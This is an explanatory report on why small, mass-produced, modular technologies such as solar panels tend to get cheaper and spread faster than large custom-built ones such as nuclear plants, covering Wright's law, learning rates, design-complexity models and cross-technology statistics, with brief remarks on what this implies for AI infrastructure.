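# Unit size and modularity as predictors of how fast technologies improve and spread

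## What granular, lumpy and modular mean, and how improvement is measured

A solar panel and a nuclear power plant both make electricity, but they are near opposite ends of the range of things people build. Factories make millions of panels to a common design. Two workers can carry one onto a roof, and anyone who wants more power can buy more panels. A nuclear plant is built on one site by a large workforce over many years, and it generates nothing while it is half-built. Panels have become far cheaper with experience, and reactors mostly have not. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) reports that solar's price has fallen by more than 25 percent with each doubling of installed capacity, while the cost of nuclear plants has risen. It also reports that at the end of 2023 the world had about 374 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity, a stagnant total, and 1,055 GW of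 solar, which was growing at 20 percent a year. Capacity figures overstate solar's share of electricity generation because panels produce nothing at night, but *Electricity in international comparison* (Kleidon, Lesch and Conser, 2025) finds that solar and wind are also supplying a growing share of the electricity generated worldwide, displacing coal and nuclear.

A body of research, most of it on energy, attributes this difference more to how people make the two technologies than to their use of sunlight or uranium. On this view, small, mass-produced, repeatable technologies tend to get cheaper and spread faster than large, custom-built ones.

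The distinction matters for forecasting AI because AI has both granular and lumpy parts. Software can be copied at almost no cost and factories make chips in large numbers, but the biggest data centers are construction projects that need as much power as a city. Extending past rates of cost decline is a sensible first guess if the pace of AI depends mostly on the granular parts, but if it depends on the lumpy ones, the record of large construction projects, which is full of delays and overruns, may be the better guide. The statistics come almost entirely from energy technologies, though, so any conclusion about AI is an extrapolation.

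### Units and modules

A unit is the smallest item that someone builds, buys and installs as a whole, such as a solar panel, a reactor or a computer chip. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, sort technologies by their units. Granular technologies have small, cheap units and grow by adding more of them, while lumpy technologies have large, costly, indivisible units and tend to grow by making each one bigger. Wilson (2023), in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation*, summarizes the contrast as replication versus up-scaling.

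"Cheap" here refers to the price of one unit, not the price of what it produces. A coal plant may well produce cheaper electricity than a rooftop panel and still be lumpy, because no one can buy a coal plant in thousand-dollar increments.

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) uses a definition of modularity from the management scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, in which the elements inside a module connect strongly to one another and relatively weakly to the elements of other modules. Designers can then work on one module without consulting the designers of the others, as long as everyone follows shared rules about how modules fit together. Problems inside one module also tend not to spread to others. The shipping container and the Lego brick are standard examples. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat modularity as a matter of degree and concede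 that there is not yet a generally accepted way to measure it.

### Size, repetition and loose connection

People who praise solar panels as modular usually mean three things: the panels are small, the factory repeats one design, and the panels are loosely coupled to one another. Solar panels have all three properties, but other technologies can have some without the rest.

English handmade shoes, an example from Flyvbjerg and colleagues, are small, but the shoemaker measures each customer and fits every pair individually. Repetition can also work with things much bigger than a panel. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg 2021) describes a program in Nepal that used local labor rather than a factory to build 20,000 schools and classrooms from three basic designs, chosen for each village according to the slope of the mountain. The program finished years ahead of schedule, which Flyvbjerg credits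 largely to the repetition, though he helped plan the program and so is not a neutral source.

Large things are often built from modules. A shipyard can weld a very large ship from sections that separate crews have already fitted out. Engineers use "modularization" in the same sense for power plants. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) uses it to mean redesigning a monolithic plant so that factories can make large assemblies and ship them to the site for installation. Such a plant is still a lumpy purchase, even though its construction is modular, because half of the assemblies can't generate any electricity.

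Flyvbjerg also describes the battery factory that Tesla began building in Nevada in 2014. Tesla planned the largest building in the world by footprint, divided into 21 blocks that could each start operating once complete. Three blocks had been built when the factory opened in July 2016, and Tesla could have stopped there and kept a working factory. The owners of the Channel Tunnel could not have scaled back this way, even though demand came to just over half of capacity, because the tunnel was unusable until it was finished.

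A manufacturer may build hundreds of aircraft to one design, but the parts of each aircraft are tightly connected. A heavier engine needs a stronger wing, which changes the weight of everything else.

Wilson and colleagues include modularity in their definition of granular, but they measure megawatts or dollars per unit, so their statistical results are about size. Flyvbjerg and colleagues make "bespoke" the opposite of "modular", which puts repetition and loose connection on a single scale. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Malhotra and Schmidt leave size out and sort technologies by design complexity, meaning how many other parts must change when one part changes, and by customization, meaning how far builders must adapt each unit to its site or user. The same technology can rank as promising under one of these schemes and as hopeless under another.

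### Wright's law and the learning rate

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Paul Wright reported that the labor time for an additional aircraft fell by about 20 percent every time production doubled. (The founding case, then, was neither small nor loosely connected, and repetition alone seems to have gone some way.) Wright was studying what aircraft cost to produce, and later researchers found the same pattern in the costs of many other products and technologies. Wright's law is the observation that cost falls as a power of cumulative production:

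C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

Here x is everything produced so far, C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of the latest, and b sets the steepness of the decline. Put 2x in place of x and the cost changes by a factor of 2^(−b), whatever x was to begin with. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls at each doubling:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical value for the factor 2^(−b), which corresponds to a b of about 0.32 and a learning rate of 20 percent. At that rate, the 200th item costs 80 percent as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64 percent as much as the 100th. Each further 20 percent reduction takes twice as many additional units as the one before.

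An experience curve is a graph of cost against cumulative production. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes it from Wright's law, the hypothesis that the curve follows a power law and is therefore a straight line on logarithmic axes. Real curves can have other shapes, and some slope upward. In those cases, b and the learning rate are both negative. Researchers call this negative learning, and nuclear power is the best-known example.

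Modest differences in the learning rate compound into large differences in cost. *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) works through the example of an energy technology that grows from 1 megawatt (MW) of installed capacity to 1 terawatt, an expansion it describes as common for successful technologies. This millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings. Suppose two technologies start at the same cost per megawatt. At a learning rate of 4 percent, the first ends at 0.96^20, or 44 percent of its starting cost. At 20 percent, the second ends at 0.80^20, or a little over 1 percent. A megawatt of the first then costs about 38 times as much as a megawatt of the second. The total cost of the first terawatt differs less, by a factor of 25, because the second technology's total includes its early, expensive megawatts.

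A learning rate is the percentage drop in price per doubling of accumulated production, not per year. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give solar panels a learning rate of 20 percent, a price drop of 90 percent over the past decade, and production that doubles about every three years. These figures are inconsistent, because ten years at that pace contain three and a third doublings, which would cut the price by only about half. A 90 percent drop would take about ten doublings. The 23 percent learning rate that Sweerts and colleagues report for solar is also too low to explain the drop. Either production grew faster than that, or something besides accumulated production pushed the price down.

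A learning rate is a good summary of how cost fell as production grew, but it does not establish that making more units made them cheaper. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law on 51 products and technologies and found that it forecast costs about as well as a simpler rule, on which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. They call the simpler rule Moore's law, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. When cumulative production grows at a constant rate, every doubling takes the same number of years, so a fixed percentage fall per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year, and the data cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Causation can also run backward, since a lower price brings in more buyers and so more production.

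The learning rate also depends on what is counted. Energy researchers usually count capacity, which can grow through more units or larger ones. If a firm that has installed 100 wind turbines of 1 MW installs 50 more of 2 MW, its cumulative capacity doubles from 100 to 200 MW, but its experience of building turbines grows by only half. If the cost per megawatt also falls, some of the decline may come from the turbines' larger size, an effect called unit scale economies. Wilson and colleagues therefore also calculate a de-scaled learning rate, which is the cost decline per doubling of the number of units after removing the savings from making each unit larger.

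The de-scaled figure still includes manufacturing scale economies, the savings from making more units in larger factories. These are separate from the savings from building larger units, and both can be large. Wilson and colleagues cite estimates that bigger factories explain over a third of the fall in solar panel costs between 2001 and 2012, and that bigger power plants explain almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970.

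### Cheaper, better and more widely used

A technology can improve by becoming cheaper, performing better or gaining more users. Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors per chip, which measures performance rather than price.

The usual measure of adoption is diffusion time, which Wilson and colleagues define as the number of years a technology takes to go from 1 percent to 50 percent of its market, or between five and six doublings of market share. This measure suits the typical course of adoption, which Kleidon and colleagues describe as exponential growth that slows as the technology nears the limit of what its market will absorb. A technology that stalls at 10 percent has no diffusion time, so a sample of completed diffusions contains no failures.

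Cost, performance and adoption can reinforce one another, as when cheaper solar panels sell better and the sales fund further cost reductions. But a technology can improve on one without the others. Nuclear power and flue gas desulfurization (equipment that strips sulfur from power-station exhaust) both have negative learning rates in the data of Wilson and colleagues, yet both spread with strong support from governments and institutions. Cars are fairly granular but took longer to spread than any other technology in that comparison, because widespread driving required new roads and changes to daily life. Lafond and colleagues cite earlier work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved significantly with hardly any accumulated production experience. A forecast that AI will get cheaper therefore doesn't imply that it will become more capable or that firms will adopt it quickly.

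### Where one unit ends

Granular and lumpy are the two ends of what Wilson and colleagues call "a continuum not a binary", and any cutoff between them is a convention. Sweerts and colleagues classify energy technologies as small below 10 kW per unit, medium between 10 kW and 100 MW, and large above 100 MW. By this standard, a solar panel of a few hundred watts is small, a wind turbine of a few megawatts is medium, and a 1,000 MW reactor is large.

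A 200 MW solar farm is also large if the farm is the unit. Solar cells make up a panel, panels make up an array and arrays make up a farm, so an analyst who picks the farm puts solar power in the same class as the reactor, though nothing physical has changed. The definition of a unit settles this case in favor of the panel, since householders buy panels and nobody installs a bare cell. Sweerts and colleagues follow a similar rule for power stations. If a coal plant has several generating lines side by side, they use the size of one line rather than the total.

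In other cases, the choice of unit is less clear. A wind farm's owner can add or remove turbines, which favors the turbine as the unit, but the grid connection serves the whole farm. Design complexity also depends on how finely a machine is divided. McNerney and colleagues note that listing its parts as "fuel system" and "electrical system" will generally yield a different complexity from listing individual components. The choice is even wider for AI, because a model, a chip and a gigawatt data center are all plausible units and are very far apart on the scale.

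## Theories of why small, repeated units should improve faster

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why small, repeated units could get cheaper faster than large, custom-built ones. Makers can build more units on a given budget, they can replace an old design sooner, a failed experiment costs less, and engineers can improve one part of a modular design without redoing the rest. These reasons depend on different properties, and the last has little to do with size, but they are easy to confuse because solar panels benefit from all four.

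### More repetitions per dollar

A gigawatt of capacity takes one large nuclear reactor or 2.5 million solar panels of 400 watts each. If both technologies started from nothing, the reactor's builder would have completed one unit after the first gigawatt, while the panel makers would have doubled their cumulative production about 21 times. At a learning rate of 20 percent, meaning that cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling, 21 doublings cut the cost of a panel by 99 percent.

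Repeating a small unit many times gives a technology a large head start, but it doesn't make the learning curve steeper. As long as units stay the same size, doubling their number also doubles capacity. Once the world has 100 GW each of nuclear and solar power, the next doubling of either takes another 100 GW, whether that means 100 reactors or 250 million panels. More repetitions can explain why a small technology is further along after the same spending, but not why its cost should fall by a larger percentage at each doubling, which is what a learning rate measures.

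*Rescaling Capital*, Dahlgren's 2014 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, gives reasons why the percentage might differ as well. Factories make small units more or less continuously and in controlled conditions, so managers can keep adjusting the process and adopt better materials and methods as they appear. Orders for large units come at long intervals, and firms lose experience in between as workers leave.

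Dahlgren also collected published learning rates to check whether they differ by unit size. He classed a technology as small if a single unit serves fewer than 100 end consumers and as large if it serves more than 10,000. The 41 rates for small technologies averaged 20.5 percent, and the 26 rates for large ones averaged 10.8 percent. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that both sets came from the same distribution. But the two sets overlap a great deal, with small technologies ranging from 3 to 41 percent and large ones from −7 to 28 percent. The large group includes nuclear power at 21 percent, a global estimate for 1975 to 1998 that is hard to reconcile with the rising costs that other researchers report. Most of the small technologies are also consumer goods such as appliances, calculators and lamps, so the groups differ in more than size.

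Large units can also be built repeatedly. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, reports that South Korea and China lowered the cost of large reactors by standardizing designs, building in series and pacing construction.

### Savings from size against savings from numbers

Engineers built ever larger plants because big equipment usually costs less per unit of capacity. They often estimate the cost of equipment by assuming that it grows as size raised to some power s, typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Under the best-known version, the "two-thirds rule" (s = 2/3), a plant eight times as large costs only four times as much, or half as much per unit of capacity. Learning has to offset this disadvantage before small units become the cheaper choice.

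Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues (2013), in *Small Modular Infrastructure*, argue that learning is generally about strong enough to do so. The comparison takes only a few lines. Suppose one large plant costs 1, and a buyer replaces it with N small units that each have 1/N of its capacity. Each small unit costs N^(−s), so before any learning the N units together cost

N · N^(−s) = N^(1−s)

With s = 2/3 and N = 1,000, the small units cost ten times as much as the large plant. Learning works in the opposite direction. Wright's law multiplies the cost of the Nth unit by N^(−b), so the disadvantage and the learning cancel when

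N^(1−s) · N^(−b) = 1, or b = 1 − s

The break-even learning rate is therefore 1 − 2^(−(1−s)). For s = 2/3 it is about 21 percent, almost exactly the average that Dahlgren found for small technologies. The formula does not depend on N, so the break-even rate is the same whether the buyer splits the plant into ten units or a million.

The learning rate that small units need to break even depends on s. It is 13 percent at s = 0.8, where larger plants save relatively little, and 24 percent at s = 0.6.

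At the break-even rate, however, only the Nth unit is cheap enough, and the buyer has to pay for all N, including the expensive early ones. The full set costs roughly N^(1−b)/(1−b) times as much as the first small unit, which exceeds the cost of the large plant by a constant factor of 1/(1−b). With b = 1/3 this factor is 1.5, so the thousand small units cost about 50 percent more than the plant they replace. For the first thousand units to match the plant's cost, the learning rate would have to be about 25 percent.

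Later buyers don't have to pay for the early units again. A second project that orders the next thousand units from the same factory pays about 88 percent of what the original large plant cost, and a tenth pays about 47 percent. Builders of large plants also learn. At Dahlgren's average of 10.8 percent, the tenth large plant would cost 68 percent as much as the first. This probably understates the cost of large plants, because the average includes savings from making each unit larger. On these figures, small units are only slightly cheaper than large plants by the second project but much cheaper by the tenth.

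This kind of pooling works only if different projects can use the same unit. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?*, a newsletter essay, points out that solar cells are much the same everywhere, so manufacturers can quickly adopt one another's improvements. The arithmetic also holds only if someone pays for the early units. Governments, including Germany's, did much of this for solar through subsidies.

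Dahlgren attributes the savings from larger equipment mainly to overheads, such as planning, design and control equipment, that cost about the same at any size. Repetition can spread many of these costs too. If large equipment were cheaper for purely physical reasons, learning could never fully catch up. One common explanation of the two-thirds rule is physical. Doubling a tank in every dimension increases its volume eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so it seems to need half as much steel per unit of volume. Dahlgren rejects this argument because the larger tank's walls must also be twice as thick to hold the same pressure, so it needs eight times as much steel. If the structure has to support its own weight, it needs even more.

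Dahlgren illustrates how far mass production can lower costs with a comparison suggested by his adviser, the physicist Klaus Lackner. Car engines and single-cycle thermal power plants both turn fuel into mechanical work, and at their best they are similarly efficient. An engine produces around 100 kW and a power-plant generator around 100 MW. The two-thirds rule implies that the engine, at a thousandth of the size, should cost ten times as much per kilowatt. It actually costs about a hundredth as much, $10 per kilowatt against $1,000. The comparison is loose because car engines aren't designed to run day and night for decades, but the power plant's longer working life would have to explain a thousandfold gap between the predicted and actual cost ratios.

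Running a thousand small machines can also take more labor than running one large one. Dahlgren found that operating costs at American power plants generally fell somewhat as generators got larger, but the advantage of size disappeared or reversed once he removed labor costs. The case for small units therefore depends on cheap automation, which he assumes is feasible now or soon will be. Small units do let an operator keep less capacity in reserve, because one failure takes out only a fraction of the total.

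*Building small* (2012), a Columbia Business School press release about this research, gives the supercomputer as the precedent. Manufacturers built increasingly powerful specialized machines until the mid-1990s, when it became cheaper to use processors and memory mass-produced by the personal computer industry. The release also lists data centers among the industries where small units were starting to take over. The servers in a data center are small, repeated units, though the building is not.

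### Faster replacement of designs

A nuclear plant can take ten years to go from feasibility study to startup, so, as Climateer observes, it takes ten years to test a new idea. Designers who wait to see how each plant performs before they start the next get three generations in 30 years, while a manufacturer that revises its product every 18 months gets 20 in the same period.

Tobias Schmidt, who co-wrote *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, describes the same problem in Roberts's podcast interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*. An engineer who thinks of an improvement to a large plant can use it only in the next plant, and if it works poorly, has to wait for the one after that to try again. On a production line, engineers can try changes continually while output grows.

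Quick replacement makes a technology improve faster per year. It raises the learning rate, which is the improvement per doubling of cumulative production, only if something is lost during long gaps, such as the experienced workers in Dahlgren's account.

Large plants also improve without being replaced. Dahlgren cites a steel mill in Horndal, Sweden, where productivity rose by about 2 percent a year for 15 years with almost no new investment, apparently because workers and managers got better at running it. Schmidt likewise expects a good deal of learning from using complex plants, even when firms build few of them.

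### Cheaper failed experiments

Most attempts to improve a design fail, so it matters how many attempts a firm can afford. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) treats each attempt as a financial option, because the firm has the right, but not the obligation, to use the resulting design. A firm that tries k designs in parallel can use the best and discard the rest. The value of trying k designs therefore depends on the expected quality of the best one, written Q(k), rather than on the average.

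If the quality of designs follows a bell curve, the best of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten is 1.54 above it, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above it. The last 90 attempts therefore add less than the first ten, and they are worthwhile only if each is cheap. A solar company can test a hundred coatings on small cells and use the best one, but nobody will build a hundred reactors to choose one design.

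The important cost here is that of a trial, which can differ from the cost of a unit. A panel is cheap, but testing an idea is expensive if it requires a new production line. Conversely, engineers can test some ideas for large machines cheaply on a computer. This works less well for the most complex technologies. According to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), they are extremely hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, and designers must learn from plants in the field.

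The benefits of cheap experiments also conflict with those of repetition, because a manufacturer that makes a million copies of one design gets a lot of practice but doesn't explore alternatives. Abhishek Malhotra, Schmidt's coauthor, warned Roberts about imposing standards too early, citing India's debate over a common battery for electric scooters. In his view, industry should find out which design is best before anyone sets a standard.

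### Independent improvement of parts

Modularity lets designers experiment on one part at a time. In *Design Rules*, Baldwin and Clark credit this freedom for much of the computer industry's rapid innovation.

Modularity helps because engineers can choose which changes to keep part by part. Suppose they redesign all ten parts of a machine, and the change in each part's value follows a bell curve centered on zero, so each new part is as likely to be worse as better. If the parts depend on each other so much that the engineers must accept or reject the whole redesign, the good and bad changes mostly cancel, and the expected gain is about 1.3 standard deviations of a single part's change in value. If they can keep the better parts and discard the rest, the expected gain is about 4.0. The ratio between the two gains grows with the square root of the number of parts.

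Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, identify three things that determine the value of experimenting on a module: how much better it could plausibly get, how much an independent experiment costs, and how visible the module is to the rest of the design. Designers can freely change a hidden module, but changing one that other modules depend on forces changes elsewhere. The value of a modular system is approximately the sum of these values across its modules, minus the cost of creating the modular architecture, which can be substantial. Modularity may also reduce performance. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) cites the view that modular designs are preferable when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance, which implies that an integrated design can be better when performance matters most.

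### A model of connected parts

McNerney and colleagues turned the idea of independent improvement into a mathematical model that produces Wright's law. It represents a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. A table called a design structure matrix records which parts affect which others. It has one row and one column for every part, with a mark wherever a change in the column's part affects the row's part. Improvement then proceeds by trial and error:

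1. Pick a part at random.
2. Use the matrix to find every part that a change to it would affect, including the part itself.
3. Draw new costs at random for all the parts in this cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before. Otherwise, reject all of them.

Suppose a part has no connections to other parts and its possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of all random draws will improve on a cost of 0.5, but only one in ten will improve on a cost of 0.1. Each success halves the cost on average, so the next success takes about twice as many attempts. As a result, the cost ends up inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

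If a change affects three parts at once, it succeeds only if their combined cost falls. The chance of that shrinks with the cube of the combined cost, so halving the cost makes the next success one-eighth as likely. This makes progress much slower, even though no individual part has become harder to improve.

In the long run, cost falls as the number of attempts raised to the power −α, where

α = 1/(γ · d\*)

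Here d\* is the design complexity, which equals the size of the cluster when all clusters are the same size, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of an individual part. The exponent α corresponds to b in Wright's law, so each value of γ · d\* implies a learning rate:

| γ · d\* | Cost after each doubling of attempts | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% |
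| 3 | 79% | 21% |
| 6 | 89% | 11% |

The last two rows happen to match Dahlgren's averages for small and large technologies. If the model fully explained the difference between these averages, the large technologies in his sample would be about twice as complex as the small ones, or their parts would be about twice as hard to improve.

The number of parts does not appear in the formula. Having more parts prolongs the slow start, but a machine with ten thousand parts will eventually improve as quickly as one with ten if changing a part affects the same small number of others in both. The model therefore gives a reason to expect modular technologies to improve faster, but no direct reason to expect small ones to. Under the model, a very large machine with loosely connected parts should improve faster than a tiny one with tightly connected parts.

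Unit size can still matter indirectly. The model counts attempts at improvement, and it yields Wright's law only if attempts grow in proportion to the number of units produced. If every new unit is a chance to try an improvement, small units allow more attempts for the same money. McNerney and colleagues mention research spending, investment and time as other possible measures of effort, and say researchers seriously disagree about which is best.

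Real parts differ in how many others they affect, and this creates bottlenecks. Engineers can make a part cheaper by changing it or by changing another part that affects it, and the easier way is whichever disturbs fewer parts. Each part therefore has a smallest cluster through which it can improve, and d\* in this case is the size of the largest of these clusters. The part that is hardest to improve determines how fast the whole design improves in the long run.

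McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design in which the part hardest to improve could improve only when a cluster of four parts was changed together, while the next hardest needed a cluster of two. As the other parts got cheaper, the hardest part came to account for most of the cost, so the total stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply on the rare occasions when that part improved. In another design, four parts tied for hardest to improve. Their irregular progress averaged out, and the total cost fell more steadily. By the same logic, if a data center's chips got cheaper much faster than its buildings, the buildings would eventually make up most of its cost.

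The model is very simple. Its inventors guess at random and learn nothing from their failures, while real engineers use science and experience. The connections between parts never change, though redesigning them is one of the main ways real products improve. Costs can also keep falling toward zero, which the price of materials prevents in real products.

Testing the model directly would require design structure matrices for many technologies with known rates of improvement. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, found only one such matrix, so they used patents instead. They read 60 patents to identify words, such as "prevent", that tend to signal that one part of a design interferes with another, chose six, and counted how often they appeared in the patents of 27 technologies. Technologies with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation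 between the annual rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the count accounts for roughly a third of the variation. This supports the model's central prediction, but word counts are a crude measure of how parts interact, and the study measured improvement in performance per year rather than in cost per doubling.

Basnet and Magee also draw on work by the engineer Daniel Whitney that suggests why some machines are hard to modularize. A machine that handles a lot of power works efficiently only if its parts match one another, and high power produces side effects, such as heat, that spread through the machine. Chips process information at very low power, so their designers can isolate one component from the next. If Whitney is right, physics limits how modular an engine or a turbine can become.

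### Design complexity and customization

*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* also considers customization. Malhotra and Schmidt reviewed published learning rates for 12 low-carbon technologies and explained the differences with a three-by-three grid. One axis is design complexity, with technologies classed as simple, design-intensive or complex. The other is the need for customization, with technologies classed as standardized, mass-customized (a common core with local adjustments) or fully customized.

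Schmidt considers a phone less complex than a wind turbine because a phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage, while a turbine with longer blades may eventually fall apart. Malhotra and Schmidt group the nine squares into three types, and the table shows where several technologies belong.

| Type | Position in the grid | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple and standardized | Solar modules, LED lamps |
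| 2 | Design-intensive, mass-customized or both | Wind turbines, electric cars, rooftop solar systems |
| 3 | Complex, customized or both | Nuclear plants, combined-cycle gas plants, carbon capture, biomass power, building retrofits |

Solar appears twice because the module is the same everywhere, but an installer has to adapt the mounting and layout to each roof. Biomass plants are hard to standardize because their design depends on what they burn. Nuclear plants are complex, and they are also customized, partly because each country has its own safety rules.

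Customization slows learning because much of what builders learn at one site doesn't apply at the next. Suppose 70 percent of a technology's initial cost is standard equipment with a learning rate of 20 percent, and the other 30 percent is site-specific work that never gets cheaper. After ten doublings of cumulative production, the equipment costs about 11 percent of its initial cost, but the whole technology still costs about 37.5 percent of its initial total. The average learning rate for the whole is about 9 percent, and the rate keeps falling as site work becomes a larger share of the total cost.

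Malhotra and Schmidt use the grid for rough forecasts. Schmidt told Roberts that it can't distinguish a learning rate of 12 percent from one of 15 percent, but it can indicate whether to expect roughly 10 to 12 percent or 20 to 25 percent. He was discussing machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, for which many forecasters had simply used solar's rate of 20 to 25 percent.

The grid's weak point is that Malhotra and Schmidt placed technologies in it by judgment, when everyone already knew that solar had become cheap and nuclear had not. The good fit is therefore less impressive than a successful prediction would be. They call for systematic, replicable ways to measure both dimensions. A technology's position can also change over time. Early wind turbines, for example, came in many designs for local conditions, and manufacturers later developed common platforms with smaller adjustments.

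### Where the theories disagree

Small modular reactors are a good test of these theories because they change the size of a unit without necessarily changing much else. Suppose a utility replaces one 1,000 MW reactor with four of 250 MW. Under the two-thirds rule, the small reactors initially cost 59 percent more per megawatt. With a learning rate of 20 percent, the fourth small reactor would be about as cheap per megawatt as the large one. With a rate of 10 percent, the small reactors wouldn't match the large one until about the 21st unit.

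If repetition drives learning, small reactors should improve faster, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance reports that learning tends to be faster for smaller modular technologies. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, shrinking a reactor doesn't change the long-run rate of improvement unless the new design also makes its parts less dependent on one another. Schmidt thinks small reactors could ideally move nuclear power from the worst corner of his and Malhotra's grid toward the middle, but a small reactor would remain customized if each country's regulator insisted on changing it.

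Large reactors built in series to a single design should benefit from both repetition and standardization, as they apparently did in South Korea and China, but the complexity of each plant should keep the improvement modest.

The theories also disagree about manufacturing. In McNerney and colleagues' model, the parts can also be steps in a production process, and adding steps does not raise the long-run rate of improvement. But Schmidt told Roberts that in his newer research with Malhotra, unpublished at the time, high learning rates seemed to require a fairly complex production process. A solar module is simple, but making one takes hundreds of steps, and much of its cost decline came from improving them, for instance by slicing silicon thinner and wasting less of it. A stone axe takes about five steps, so its makers soon run out of things to improve. The model does not include this limit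 because its parts can get cheaper forever.

Data on unit size alone can't settle these disagreements. Solar modules are small, standardized and simple, while nuclear plants are large, customized and complex, so the correlations that Wilson and colleagues found between unit size and the pace of improvement fit all of these theories.

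## Comparisons of unit size, cost decline and adoption across technologies

Most of the statistical evidence comes from two studies published in the spring of 2020. Wilson and colleagues compared energy technologies by how fast they spread, how fast they got cheaper and how long they last, while Sweerts and colleagues looked only at learning rates. In both studies, technologies with smaller units tended to do better, but the relationship was loose. A much larger study of adoption in 2026 found the same tendency overall, but not among technologies bought mainly by firms.

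### Energy technologies on a single scale

Wilson and colleagues compared technologies by unit size in megawatts or unit cost in dollars, which are nearly interchangeable because bigger units almost always cost more. The size axis for learning rates runs from about a thousandth of a watt to a gigawatt, and the adoption sample includes household appliances, refineries, pipelines and power plants.

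They then fitted a line relating unit size or unit cost to one outcome at a time. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong by chance if none existed. The last column gives the approximate number of technologies in each comparison, inferred from R² and the p-value.

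| Comparison | R² | p-value | Implied number of technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost and diffusion time | 0.22 | 0.005 | about 35 |
| Unit size and conventional learning rate | 0.33 | 0.0007 | about 31 |
| Unit size and de-scaled learning rate | 0.33 | 0.025 | about 15 |
| Unit cost and technical lifetime | 0.80 | below 0.0001 | about 21 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain any of these results, but they are of limited use for forecasting. An R² of 0.22 leaves 78 percent of the variation in diffusion times unexplained. Predicting diffusion times from unit cost would produce errors only about 12 percent smaller than guessing the average every time. With an R² of 0.33, errors would be about 18 percent smaller.

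If unit costs (on a logarithmic scale) and diffusion times both follow bell curves, the cheaper of two randomly chosen technologies will spread faster about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The smaller of the two will have the higher learning rate about 70 percent of the time.

R² measures how tightly the points cluster around a line, but not how steep the line is. Wilson, De Stercke and Zimm (2023), in *Building back better*, give the equation for adoption, with unit cost in pounds:

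diffusion time in years = 1.28 · ln(unit cost) + 17.6

Each tenfold increase in unit cost adds 2.9 years to the time a technology takes to go from 1 percent to 50 percent of its market. A £100 device should take between 23 and 24 years, and a £1 billion power plant about 44 years. The plant's unit cost is ten million times higher, but its diffusion time is less than twice as long. On this evidence, being small and cheap helps a technology spread, but it doesn't make adoption quick in absolute terms.

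The 2023 paper uses the 2020 result to grade 93 government pandemic recovery programs, but it does not test the relationship again.

The learning results provide only limited evidence that the relationship holds after removing the savings from larger units. The R² is the same, but the de-scaled sample is half as large and excludes devices below about 100 watts. Two large technologies, nuclear power and flue gas desulfurization, also have strongly negative learning rates in both comparisons. In a sample of about 15, two such points can strongly affect the slope of the fitted line.

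Unit cost is by far most closely related to lifetime. Cheap units tend to last a few years and the most expensive ones several decades, which is not very surprising, because few buyers would spend a billion dollars on something that wore out in five years. Lifetime matters because owners of short-lived equipment replace it sooner, and each replacement is a chance to adopt a newer design.

The adoption result is hard to interpret. Cheap technologies may spread faster because people replace them more often, rather than because they are cheap. They also tend to have fewer parts (R² = 0.77 between unit cost and number of component parts). Comparing one pair of variables at a time can't separate these influences.

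### Exceptions and conditions

Cars spread more slowly than any other technology in this sample and are the most obvious exception in the adoption data. The equation would predict a diffusion time of only about 30 years for a £20,000 car, and longer times for technologies whose units cost thousands of times as much.

Flue gas desulfurization is an exception to the pattern for learning. In a 2023 talk, Wilson used it as an analogy for carbon capture, which also removes a pollutant from exhaust gas, and concluded that rapid cost improvement through learning was not realistic for lumpy technologies. The analogy is sensible for carbon capture, but it is weak support for a general rule about lumpy technologies because his own slides mark flue gas desulfurization as an outlier.

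Wilson and colleagues also set out conditions under which small units have an advantage, the most basic being that the small technology can replace the large one. Solar panels and nuclear reactors both generate electricity, and an electric bicycle can replace some car trips, but no small-unit technology can replace a long-haul flight or a cement works. Substitutes can also differ in quality. They count both a solar lantern and a grid connection as access to electricity, though the two affect a household's standard of living very differently.

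Standardization is another condition, because manufacturers can't mass-produce a technology cheaply until firms converge on a dominant design instead of each making a different version. Standards can then be hard to change, as with railway gauges, so a technology made of small units may end up as entrenched as the one it replaced.

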